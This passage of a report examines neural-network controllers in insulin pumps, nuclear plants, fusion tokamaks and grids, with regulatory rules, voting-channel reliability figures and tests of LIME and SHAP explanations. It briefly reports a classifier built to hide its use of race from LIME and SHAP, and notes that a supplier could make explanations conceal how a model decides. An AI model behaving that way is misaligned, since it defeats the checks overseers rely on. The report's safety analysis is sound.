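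Evidence on exercise is more limited. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes a 16-week study in which a reinforcement-learning system advised 15 adults on doses for high-fat meals and for exercise after eating. The participants spent less time with low glucose after such meals, but the study had no control group. Users of current automated systems still commonly have to plan for exercise themselves.

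In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) applied formal verification to a similar problem. They trained a neural network to dose an antibiotic and proved that its doses never take the drug above a set limit, however long the treatment lasts. To do this, they verified a property of the network that implies safety at every later step. An equivalent proof for insulin would be harder because the danger comes from low glucose, which depends on food, exercise and illness as well as insulin. The proof would have to assume limits on these other factors.

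### Approval and later changes

No neural-network controller appears to have been cleared for sale as of late 2026. The marketed systems use other kinds of algorithm. According to *The CRUMB study*, Tandem's t:slim X2 pump uses model predictive control and Medtronic's MiniMed 780G uses proportional-integral-derivative control. The second method calculates a dose from how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. Control-IQ, the system that runs on Tandem's pump, also grew out of UVA research but is separate from UVA's neural network. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved Control-IQ for people with type 1 diabetes aged 2 and over. In August 2025 UVA Health said its researchers would deploy systems based on neural networks "over the next couple of years".

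The FDA regulates the whole system as a medical device. Its guidance for artificial pancreas systems, *The Content of Investigational Device Exemption (IDE) and Premarket Approval (PMA) Applications*, covers both permission to test an unapproved device on people and approval to sell it. The testing stage also applies to conventional algorithms. For example, the pump maker Insulet got an exemption in March 2026 for a system that needs no meal entries and is testing it in up to 350 adults with type 2 diabetes, according to Close Concerns' *Insulet initiates EVOLVE pivotal trial for fully closed-loop AID in T2D*.

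In August 2025 the FDA published *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, its final guidance on what happens when a manufacturer retrains a network. A manufacturer can submit a plan with its original application describing the changes it intends to make and how it will assess them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. Other changes may still require one, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance is not legally binding.

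A plan for an insulin controller might allow retraining on data from more users if the new network passes a fixed set of tests with simulated patients and sensor faults, and if time with glucose below 70 mg/dL does not rise for the worst-off fifth of patients. Removing the need for users to enter meals would change what the device does, so it probably would not fit such a plan.

Kovatchev's longer-term goal is a network that keeps learning from its user. That could help patients whom an average controller serves badly, like the virtual ones above. But each user would eventually have a different network, and none would be exactly the one the manufacturer tested. A plan could limit how far each network may move from the original, or require an automatic test before every update takes effect. Either way, the evidence for safety would depend more on the update procedure than on any particular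 network.

### Whether a patient can question a dose

A patient can judge a meal dose because they know what they have eaten. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* (Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of a neural network that detected meals from glucose and insulin data and recommended a dose. Participants or staff adjusted the dose for 54.5 percent of the meals that the network detected correctly. The changes were small, averaging 0.35 units across all participants, and only one was a reduction. Such a check may be most useful when no meal was eaten, since about one in six of the detector's alerts was false.

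Having the patient check each dose works less well for the small doses that a pump gives every five minutes. Spending 30 seconds on each would take 2.4 hours a day, and about a third of them arrive while the patient is asleep. The patient also has little to judge them by. *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* describes a simulation in which the controller's doses did not always follow the sensor readings and had no clear direct relationship with carbohydrate intake. A patient who noticed this could not tell whether the controller was anticipating a change or making a mistake.

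A neural network may change little for most patients, who cannot check a conventional controller's calculations either. It mainly creates difficulties for the engineers and doctors who investigate a night of poor glucose control. With model predictive control, they can look up the glucose level that the algorithm predicted and see whether the sensor, the model of the patient or the dose limit was at fault. With a network that imitates such an algorithm, they can still run the original on the same readings and see whether it would have given the same dose. They cannot make this comparison for a controller that learned its own strategy by reinforcement learning, because there is no original algorithm to run.

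## Nuclear plants and industrial control: keeping networks out of safety functions

In an emergency, simple equipment shuts a nuclear reactor down without using neural networks. Equipment that performs a safety function, such as stopping the chain reaction or cooling the core, has to meet standards that nobody can yet show a neural network meets. This keeps networks out of safety functions, although regulators have not banned them specifically. The exclusion is a safeguard even if networks elsewhere in the plant remain opaque.

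### How a reactor shuts itself down

A power reactor has one system for control and another for protection. The control system keeps the plant running by adjusting power, pressure and water levels. The protection system watches for dangerous readings and "trips" the reactor, which means shutting it down by inserting rods that absorb neutrons. US rules require the two to be separate, so that a fault in the control system cannot disable the protection. In plants built by the US manufacturer Combustion Engineering, they do not even share sensors, according to NRC's *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The protection system in these plants works as follows:

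1. Four separate channels each measure the same quantity, such as the pressure of the cooling water.
2. Each channel compares its reading with a threshold and votes for a trip if the reading has reached it.
3. Logic circuits check all six possible pairs of channels (AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD). If both channels in any pair have voted, circuit breakers open.
4. The breakers cut the current to the magnetic devices that hold the rods, and the rods shut the reactor down.

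Suppose the high-pressure threshold is 165 bar, and channels A to D read 166, 164, 167 and 163. A and C are above the threshold, so the reactor trips. Both votes must concern the same quantity. If A reports high pressure and C reports a low water level, the reactor does not trip.

The relays need current to keep the reactor running, so a loss of power to the protection system also trips it.

### Why two votes out of four

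With a single channel, one faulty sensor could prevent a necessary trip. With two channels, either of which could trip the reactor, one false reading would shut the plant down unnecessarily. Requiring two votes out of three solves both problems, but engineers have to put a channel in the tripped state to test it, and one false reading from either of the others would then shut the plant down. With four channels, they can bypass the one they are testing and still have a two-out-of-three system.

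To see how much voting helps, suppose that each channel has a 1 percent chance of missing a real emergency and, over some period, a 1 percent chance of a false alarm. A two-out-of-four system misses an emergency only if at least three channels fail:

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

| Votes needed | Chance of missing an emergency | Chance of a false trip |
|---|---|---|
| One channel only | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
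| One out of two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Two out of three | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Two out of four | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 1,700 |

These figures assume that the channels fail independently. If 1 percent of each channel's failures affected all four at once, the chance of missing an emergency would be 26 times as high, at about 1 in 9,600.

Shared mistakes are a serious problem for neural networks. Four copies of one network, reading nearly the same values, would tend to make the same mistake together, so voting among them would achieve little. Engineers could train four different networks, but these would probably learn from the same simulated accidents and could still share mistakes. In the grid experiments by Pan and colleagues, an attacker trained against one controller could defeat others too.

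### Thirty minutes without operators

Fuel keeps producing heat after a trip because of radioactive decay, so a reactor stays safe only if something cools it. Automatic systems start the cooling. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, explains that designers are expected to make these systems large enough that nobody has to intervene for about 30 minutes.

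Other bodies use similar figures but count from different moments. The Western European regulators' association counts 30 minutes from the event that starts the accident, whereas ONR counts from when the operators receive the signal. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

ONR did not derive the figure from measurements of how quickly operators respond. The reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident starts, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. The rule gives them time to think by assuming that they do nothing useful for half an hour:

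time when manual action is complete = the longer of (30 minutes) and (time to detect, diagnose and plan) + time to act

Suppose analysts estimate that operators need 12 minutes to diagnose a fault and 5 minutes to start a pump. The operators would probably finish after 17 minutes, but the designer may count on the pump only after 35 minutes. Manual operation is therefore acceptable if the plant needs the pump within 45 minutes, but the designer is expected to automate the pump if the plant needs it within 25.

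Operators may still act earlier to start a safety system themselves or try to restore one that has failed. The design should prevent them from switching off a safety system that is working correctly while the plant still needs it, as operators did at Three Mile Island.

The rule has exceptions. ONR accepts that a crane driver can respond to an alarm sooner, because the driver is already involved in the task and the right response is always to stop. Existing plants can also argue case by case for earlier manual action.

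Few other systems in this report could meet such a standard. Under a 30-minute rule, the coils that Spanish grid operators were connecting by hand during the 2025 blackout would have had to switch automatically.

### The three regulators' principles

In CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators sort uses of AI by how much the system decides for itself and how badly a failure could affect safety or security. Their four categories amount to this:

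| | AI advises and people decide | AI acts with little or no supervision |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Most freedom to use AI | People have less time to respond to faults, so the system needs careful maintenance |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | People must check each output thoroughly before using it, as when AI helps to design a safety system | People may have no time to check, so the AI must work correctly or a more robust system must limit the harm |

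The last category includes reactor control and protection algorithms that AI has optimised. The three regulators do not prohibit these algorithms, and they say their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. But they write that some failures would have such severe consequences that using AI would be "very challenging to justify".

The regulators' main technical reason is that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. The voting calculation above assumes a 1 percent failure rate for each channel, but engineers would have no reliable figure for a neural network. The regulators also doubt that testing could provide one, because most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance.

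They therefore recommend using the simplest technology that can do the job, and getting assurance from the equipment around a network. For example, a conventional device might limit a network's output to a range in which every value is safe. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultants' report for ONR, points out that such limits do not justify using the network. A random number generator behind the same limits would be equally safe, so the operator also has to show that the network does the job better than conventional equipment.

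Low-risk uses of AI can affect safety indirectly. In the regulators' example, an AI system analyses maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then fails more often, and each failure can trip the reactor and put unnecessary demands on its protection system.

### What regulators have done since

None of the three regulators appears to have approved a neural network for a reactor safety function as of late 2026. In Britain, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), also written for ONR, describes three phases:

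| Phase | Years | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 1 to 2 | Identify gaps in regulation and evidence |
| First uses | 1 to 5 | Accept AI in systems that need only modest reliability |
| Mature uses | 3 to 10 | Justify AI in critical systems, such as those in control rooms |

In March 2026 the consultants judged that the industry was still early in the first phase. They recommended developing methods for networks with limited control before attempting full autonomy, and accepted that AI may never be feasible in some safety-critical roles.

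ONR is also rewriting the safety principles that contain its 30-minute rule and plans to publish the new version by the end of 2026. Its consultation document (ONR, 2026) updates the terminology for programmable safety systems but announces no new principle for neural networks. It mentions AI only as a tool that helped with the drafting.

### Where plants use AI now

AI has spread quickly in US nuclear plants, but mainly as a source of information. In August 2026 Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, a virtual assistant for commercial plants developed with industry bodies (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, 2026). Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), quoting IEEE Spectrum, reports that nearly all 94 US reactors have had the chance to adopt AI this year and that most have done so. Patel's *What Does Fleetwide AI Actually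 Mean for the U.S. Nuclear Industry?* (2026) describes how staff struggle to find the right document among decades of operating experience, research and regulatory guidance.

Engineers at Purdue University adjusted a research reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) describes this as the first such experiment in the United States. This kind of control does not require a neural network, and adjusting a reactor's power is a separate task from protecting the reactor.

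### Guidance for other industries

Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors or controls physical processes, such as those in power stations, factories and water works. In December 2025 nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, issued voluntary advice on using AI in operational technology. The advice, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), gives examples of current and possible uses. Most involve predicting maintenance needs or warning operators of unusual readings, but some modern industrial controllers already run small trained models that detect local faults, balance loads and help keep equipment in a known safe state.

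The agencies' firmest advice is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because it may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. It is less clear how far this advice applies to a small network that reads sensors. For machine learning in general, the agencies advise operators to limit active control without a human in the loop, and they warn that problems can escalate before anyone notices.

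The agencies state that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning physical safety. They advise the companies involved, including the AI supplier and the equipment vendor, to agree in advance on who does what. They also want operators to keep their manual skills and to check a network's output against other evidence, such as a reading from a separate temperature sensor.

CISA and its partners recommend that every AI-enabled process be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. They also recommend that companies set thresholds for the switch, such as a minimum level of performance for the neural network. In a fast process, only conventional automation would take over quickly enough, as in the Simplex architecture.

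### A network in charge of a fusion plasma

In 2022 researchers reported giving a deep neural network direct control of TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne, Switzerland. A tokamak uses magnetic coils to hold a plasma, an extremely hot gas of charged particles, away from the walls of a ring-shaped chamber. If the coils respond wrongly, the plasma can hit the wall within milliseconds, too quickly for a person to correct the error.

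*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network in a simulator and then used it on the TCV tokamak without further training. The network read 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. Conventional controllers started each plasma and handed control to the network at a set moment. The network then held the plasma in several shapes, and in one experiment it held two separate plasmas in the chamber at once.

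A control failure would have done little harm. The plasma would have touched the wall, cooled and disappeared, and no customer depended on it for electricity. By a rough calculation, the chamber holds less than a milligram of fuel, and fusion has no chain reaction that could run out of control. A sudden loss of plasma strains the machine, but TCV's builders expected such losses and lined the chamber with graphite tiles.

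TCV's construction was therefore the main protection. The researchers also ended simulated attempts when the network broke operating limits, and they discouraged it from entering conditions that the simulator represented poorly. Neither step guaranteed that the network would behave well on the real machine.

Adelard lists three ways to justify an AI component that might fail: its failures do no serious harm, other equipment prevents the harm, or the component removes larger risks than it creates. The first justification applies to the TCV experiment but not to a power reactor's protection system, where a missed trip could damage the fuel.

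*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi et al., 2023) describes controllers that improved the accuracy of the plasma's shape by up to 65 percent in simulation and were also tested on the TCV tokamak. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim et al., 2024) describes a network that adjusted the heating and shape of the plasma at DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego, before an instability could develop. In October 2025, Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced that they would work together on control of SPARC, a tokamak under construction in Massachusetts.

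Failure becomes less tolerable as tokamaks grow. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, is designed to carry a plasma current of 15 million amperes, compared with at most about 1 million in TCV. A sudden loss of plasma in ITER could do serious damage, so its designers cannot treat such a loss as a routine experimental result.

### What exclusion costs

Plants that keep networks out of safety functions may miss some emergencies that a network could have caught. A network could in principle recognise a developing fault from a pattern across many sensors before any one reading reaches its threshold. The three regulators also expect AI to help plants analyse more data and keep workers away from radiation.

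Plants could get some of the first benefit without giving up the conventional system. One possible use in Adelard's route map is a network that can trip a reactor, with a conventional system or an operator as backup. If the network can add a trip but never block one, it cannot make the plant miss an emergency that the conventional system would have caught.

The drawback is more false trips. Suppose a network catches 90 percent of the emergencies that the two-out-of-four system misses, but has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in the same period as before. The chance of a missed emergency falls from 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 2.5 million, while the chance of a false trip rises from 1 in 1,700 to about 1 in 94. Adding the network would be worthwhile only if it had very few false alarms, particularly since each false trip also strains equipment.

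Networks kept out of safety functions may also still affect safety. A network that only gives advice can determine what happens if operators have no time to check it. Adelard rates advisory systems as low-risk in general but warns that one could be highly dangerous if it misled operators during critical operations. Some of its errors would be too plausible for a person or a conventional monitor to notice. Operators may also stop checking a system that is usually right, as the driver studies found.

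The 30-minute rule resolves much of this objection in a nuclear plant. During the first half hour, no one needs to follow the network's advice, and bad advice should not be able to make operators switch off a safety system that is working correctly. After that, operators have had time to check the advice against their instruments.

This protection is weaker in a severe accident beyond what the plant was designed for. The 30-minute expectation does not apply to emergency actions then, and operators have little experience of such accidents outside exercises. ONR tells inspectors to treat any claim about quick human action during them with "considerable caution". Operators might most want a network's advice in this situation, when they would also find it hardest to judge.

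Many other industries have no equivalent of the half hour. A grid operator who receives a recommendation with 60 seconds left and needs two minutes to check it can only accept it or ignore it. Automatic equipment that engineers have checked beforehand should make such a decision instead.

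## Explanation methods as a safeguard

An operator might be able to judge a network's recommendation in 60 seconds if it came with a reason. Post hoc explanation methods try to supply one by running a second calculation on the network's output, for example to estimate which inputs influenced it most. Engineers could use the result to look for faults before deployment, operators to decide whether to intervene during an event, and investigators to find the cause of an accident.

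### Reading takes time too

Anyone who acts on an explanation has to wait for it and read it first:

time to compute + time to read + time to decide + time to act < available time

Most adults read about four words a second, so a 30-word explanation takes about 7.5 seconds to read. The driver in the takeover example has 4.6 seconds to start braking, and the Spanish grid operators had about 3 seconds after the losses near Badajoz. Neither could have finished reading the explanation in time, however accurate it was. A chart is quicker to take in, but the person still has to judge whether the reason it gives is good.

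### LIME: a simple model around one decision

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs no access to a network's parameters. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe how it works:

1. Make many altered copies of the input.
2. Run the network on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the network's outputs.

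The simple model is the one that minimises this total over all the copies:

sum of *e*^(−distance²/*σ*²) × (network's output − simple model's output)²

The setting *σ* determines how far from the original input a copy can be and still count. It can change the explanation a great deal, as the eight-parameter braking network shows. That network wrongly speeds the car up when the gap is 50 metres and the closing speed is 5 metres per second. Only unit B is on there, so if *σ* is small, LIME finds:

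braking = 0.66 − 0.55*g* + 0.99*s*

This is exact near that point. At closing speeds above about 9 metres per second, unit A is on as well, and the network's formula becomes 1.62 − 1.27*g* + 3.87*s*. A larger *σ* mixes the two regions, so LIME may report that closing speed matters much more.

LIME can still reveal when a model makes predictions for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94 percent accuracy. The explanation showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. The test messages had the same headers, so relying on them did not lower the measured accuracy.

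On a laptop in 2016, LIME took less than 3 seconds to use 5,000 altered copies of an input to explain a conventional model's output, but about 10 minutes to explain an image network's output. Computers are faster now, but LIME still has to run the network many times to explain each output.

### SHAP: dividing an output among the inputs

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. In Lundberg and Lee (2017), *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the inputs are the players and the output is the winnings. The contribution of input *i* is:

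*φᵢ* = sum over all *S* of [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(*S* and *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the size of that group. The term *f*(*S*) is the expected output given only the inputs in *S*. The result is the average change that input *i* makes to the expected output, over every order in which the inputs could be added.

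With two inputs there are two orders, each with a weight of ½. This example compares the braking network's bad decision with its good one at 25 metres and 10 metres per second, which serves as the baseline:

| Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Braking command |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 2.04 |
| 50 | 10 | −0.86 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 5 | −1.60 |

contribution of gap = ½ × (−0.86 − 2.04) + ½ × (−1.60 − 0.38) = −2.44

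contribution of closing speed = ½ × (0.38 − 2.04) + ½ × (−1.60 + 0.86) = −1.20

The two contributions add up to −3.64, the full difference between the decisions. According to this explanation, the car sped up mainly because the gap was wide, which sounds sensible. An engineer can see the fault only by doing the same calculation for the physical formula, *v*²/(2*d*). In that formula, the gap contributes −0.63 and the closing speed −1.13, so the network gives the gap about four times the influence it should have.

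The explanation also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a car 50 metres away and closing at 10 metres per second, the gap is unchanged, so it contributes nothing.

Calculating each input's contribution exactly requires covering every combination of known and unknown inputs, and n inputs have 2ⁿ combinations. Seven inputs have 128. An image divided into 50 regions has about 10¹⁵, which would take about 36,000 years at a millisecond each. Practical methods therefore run the network on a sample of combinations and estimate the contributions from the results.

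*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) points out that the standard version of these explanation methods also makes a simplifying assumption, that inputs vary independently. But voltages at neighbouring points on a grid rise and fall together, so changing one alone creates a state that could not occur. The explanation then partly reflects how the network behaves in impossible conditions.

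*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how researchers explain a controller by treating the system's state as the input and the action as the output, then calculating how much each input contributes to the action across many states. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) applies this method to a learned controller of an industrial compressed-air system. Engineers can plot each reading against its contribution to check whether the controller responds to pressure in a physically plausible way. They can also examine single decisions in unusual conditions.

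### Tests of faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if the inputs it ranks highest are the ones that most affected the output. Early experiments gave reasons to doubt that existing methods are faithful. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced the parameters of trained image networks with random numbers, and some methods still highlighted nearly the same parts of each image. In 2020 Slack and colleagues built a classifier that used race to decide real cases but ignored it for the artificial copies that LIME and SHAP create, so the explanations often named harmless inputs instead. In 2022 Krishna and colleagues found that popular methods frequently disagreed about which inputs mattered most.

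Newer studies score faithfulness numerically. *TimeSAE* (2026) explains that the true importance of each input is rarely known, so researchers usually remove inputs and see how the output changes. A score of 1 means the explanation's ranking of the inputs matches the measured effects, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

*MotionBench-XAI* (2026) compares five versions of SHAP that differ in what they substitute for a removed input. The table gives some of their scores for one model of human movement and one of heart recordings (ECGs).

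| Replacement for a removed input | Movement, by time | Movement, by joint | ECG, by time | ECG, by electrode signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Average value | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Values from other recordings | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Values from one generative network | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Values from another generative network | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

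The score for the same movement model ranges from 0.03 to 0.91 depending on a technical choice that an operator would never see. The best choice for one column is the worst for another, so engineers would have to retest the explanation method for each network.

Explanation methods are improving. *GRAIL* (2026), a method based on game theory, beat twelve others on data that included heart recordings, engine noise and measurements from semiconductor production. Its scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.92. The test removed inputs in the way GRAIL was designed for, which may have favoured it.

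The direction of an influence can be harder to estimate than its size. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes an experiment that changed 116 internal features of a language model and compared the effects with SHAP's estimates. The estimates of importance had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the real effects, but the estimates of direction had no reliable correlation with them. In a car, a direction error could mean mistaking a reason to brake for a reason to speed up.

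### Tests of stability

A useful method should also give similar explanations for nearly identical inputs. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) argues that when several explanations of one output differ, at most one can be the true rationale. On a neural network trained on financial data, both LIME and SHAP scored below 0.50, which *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) treats as highly unstable.

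Comparisons from 2026 are more favorable to SHAP. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) finds it generally more stable than LIME, though no method can be expected to perform best on every dataset. In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026), LIME's explanations of a neural network became less stable as the recorded sequences got longer (correlation −0.66). This is a concern for controllers that read long histories of sensor data.

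Evidence from infrastructure data is limited. In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026) explain one network that detects power faults from six inputs and another that predicts buildings' energy use from seven. They report nearly perfect stability and fidelity in the abstract, but in the body of the paper they call SHAP's results for the energy network highly sensitive to small changes. Their fidelity score for SHAP only checks that the contributions add up to the output, which SHAP is designed to ensure, so swapping the two contributions in the braking example would not change the score.

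Models are also harder to explain when their inputs are time series, because earlier readings influence later ones. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that a single score for each input cannot faithfully describe how a time-series model works overall.

### The dispute over explanation and reliability

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining opaque models and use interpretable models instead. A simple explanation of a complicated network must be wrong somewhere, because otherwise it could replace the network. If the explanation is wrong for one decision in ten, the user does not know which decisions those are. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate, at least when each input has a clear meaning, as a pressure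 or voltage reading does, unlike a single pixel.

The philosopher Alex John London made the opposing case the same year, using medicine as his example. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience and testing had shown that it was effective. London argues that people should likewise demand tested reliability from an opaque model, and that insisting on an explanation could harm patients by leading people to choose a less accurate model.

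London's argument works best where tests can establish reliability. Researchers testing aspirin can observe the outcome that matters in thousands of patients, but engineers cannot observe thousands of continental blackouts. Rudin's argument is stronger for such rare failures, since an engineer can read a rule and work out what it would do in a situation that has never occurred. However, readable rules can still be unsuitable, as Spain's load-shedding rules were for the collapse there. For some small networks, such as the ACAS Xu networks, formal proof can avoid the need to settle this dispute.

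### Controllers turned into readable rules

Engineers can also train a network and then fit a readable model to its decisions, a method called distillation. If they deploy the readable model as the controller in place of the network, they don't need to check whether it explains the network faithfully.

*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2026) measures what is lost when simpler models replace a neural network that controls a wind farm. A Belgian wind farm pays a penalty or earns a reward when its output differs from its schedule, depending on whether the difference helps to balance the grid. The researchers used deep reinforcement learning to train a network to adjust the output, then converted it into several simpler models. They tested these in simulation with six months of real data from a 370-megawatt offshore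 farm.

| Controller | Reduction in imbalance costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 93% |
| Sum of curves, unedited | 89% |
| Sum of curves, edited using expert knowledge | 82% |
| Decision tree, up to three questions | 77% |
| Decision tree, up to two questions | 62% |
| Price threshold, a common industry rule | 54% |

The "sum of curves" adds up one curve for each input and a few charts for pairs of inputs, so a person can see how each reading changes the command. This let the researchers find a fault in the unedited model, which tended to keep the farm on whichever side of its schedule it was already on. That makes sense while the farm is deliberately holding back power, but at other times it would prolong a forecasting error regardless of what the grid needed. They restricted the effect to times when the farm is deliberately holding back power. The edited version in the table also gives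 more weight to decisions with more money at stake.

The edited model costs about €137 more than the network every 15 minutes, or roughly €4.8 million a year at the same rates. An owner might accept that cost to avoid deploying a controller nobody can explain. The common industry rule is as readable as the edited model but performs much worse, so the network was useful as a source of better rules.

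Distillation does not always reduce performance. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) converted a network that reroutes power on a simulated 14-substation grid into a decision tree with 100 possible endpoints. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3 percent of test states. In 100 runs of up to three weeks, it kept the grid running to the end 59 times, compared with 37 for the network and 3 for a controller that did nothing.

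The network had little training and sometimes chose actions at random, which probably explains why the tree that copied it did better. In one run, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120 percent of its capacity. Dmitruka and Freivalds therefore recommend separate safety filters and a conservative backup.

The tree also used different information from the network, relying mainly on how equipment was connected, whereas the network responded mainly to how heavily the lines were loaded. So although an engineer can read the tree to see what it will do, it would be a poor guide to why the network acted.

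Trees also have a practical limit, which is that they can produce only a fixed set of outputs. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), the original network balances a pole and holds it still, while the tree version keeps it swinging within a narrow range. Constant switching between outputs could wear out heavy equipment.

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) reports that extracted trees are also often too large for people to understand. Its method simplifies a tree step by step and keeps a change only if a statistical test indicates that performance has not fallen unacceptably. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes how to train a tree directly, which avoids any loss from converting a network into a tree.

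### Research on networks' internal mechanisms

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network computes its output. They look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that match something a person can name, and circuits, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as groups of components that interact to produce a behaviour. Most of this work has been on language and images. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) notes that relatively little had been done on robots.

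*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) applied an explanation method to networks that control robot arms from camera images. A second network converted the controller's internal activity into a long list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which were zero at any moment. The researchers used a fixed rule to name some of the features, such as "gripper closing next", and counted a name only if it still fitted in new recordings.

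They then forced individual features to a high value while a simulated robot was moving. In one controller, this worked as expected for twelve of fourteen movements, raising the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25 percent to at least 92 percent. In another controller, the arm moved along the correct axis but in the opposite direction. The feature had predicted the movement correctly, but using it to steer would have sent the arm the wrong way.

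The features were more useful for detecting failures than for explaining them. In simulated tasks with one controller, a monitor that used them caught 99 percent of failures and gave a false alarm in 3 percent of successful runs. On a real robot putting a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, the best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm, typically two seconds before the human operator stopped the arm. A language model then wrote a short diagnosis from the features, but named the right failure in only 3 of the 8 cases the researchers could score.

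Two seconds is too short for a person to read a diagnosis, but an automatic system could use the alarm to switch to a backup controller. Ahmed and colleagues did not test such a switch. A robot arm can also simply stop, unlike an aircraft or a grid.

Two large AI companies have become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to understand networks fully towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months, including investigating why the company's models misbehaved in real incidents. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams work mainly on language models, and their changes of plan don't rule out fully explaining a much smaller controller.

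### Which uses the evidence supports

Explanations are most useful for finding faults before deployment. If an explanation gives an absurd reason for a network's behavior, engineers can test whether the network really works that way, so even an unreliable method can be useful. A sensible explanation is much weaker evidence that a network is safe. The braking network was faulty even though its explanation was plausible, and a supplier could build a model whose explanations conceal how it really makes decisions. *The Black Box Problem* concludes that current methods are not robust or stable enough to guarantee safety, and the results from 2025 and 2026 support that. A regulator should not accept an explanation in place of tests, a proof or a safety filter.

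During an event lasting seconds, only an automatic system can use information about the neural network's internal state. When operators have several minutes, they usually learn more by checking the proposed action with a power-flow program than by reading an explanation of why the neural network proposed it.

After an accident, investigators have time to test an explanation. If SHAP attributes a command to a false pressure reading, they can correct that reading in the recording and run the network again. If the command does not change, that reading alone did not cause it. They can do this only if the operator has kept the recording and the exact version of the network.

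## Legal duties of human oversight and liability for failures

From December 2027, EU law will require that people can effectively oversee certain AI systems while they run. It is unclear what that duty means for a controller that issues a command every 20 milliseconds, because nobody can correct an individual command in time. Victims injured by such a system have traditionally had to prove that it was defective, which is hard when the system is opaque.

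### Which infrastructure systems count as high-risk

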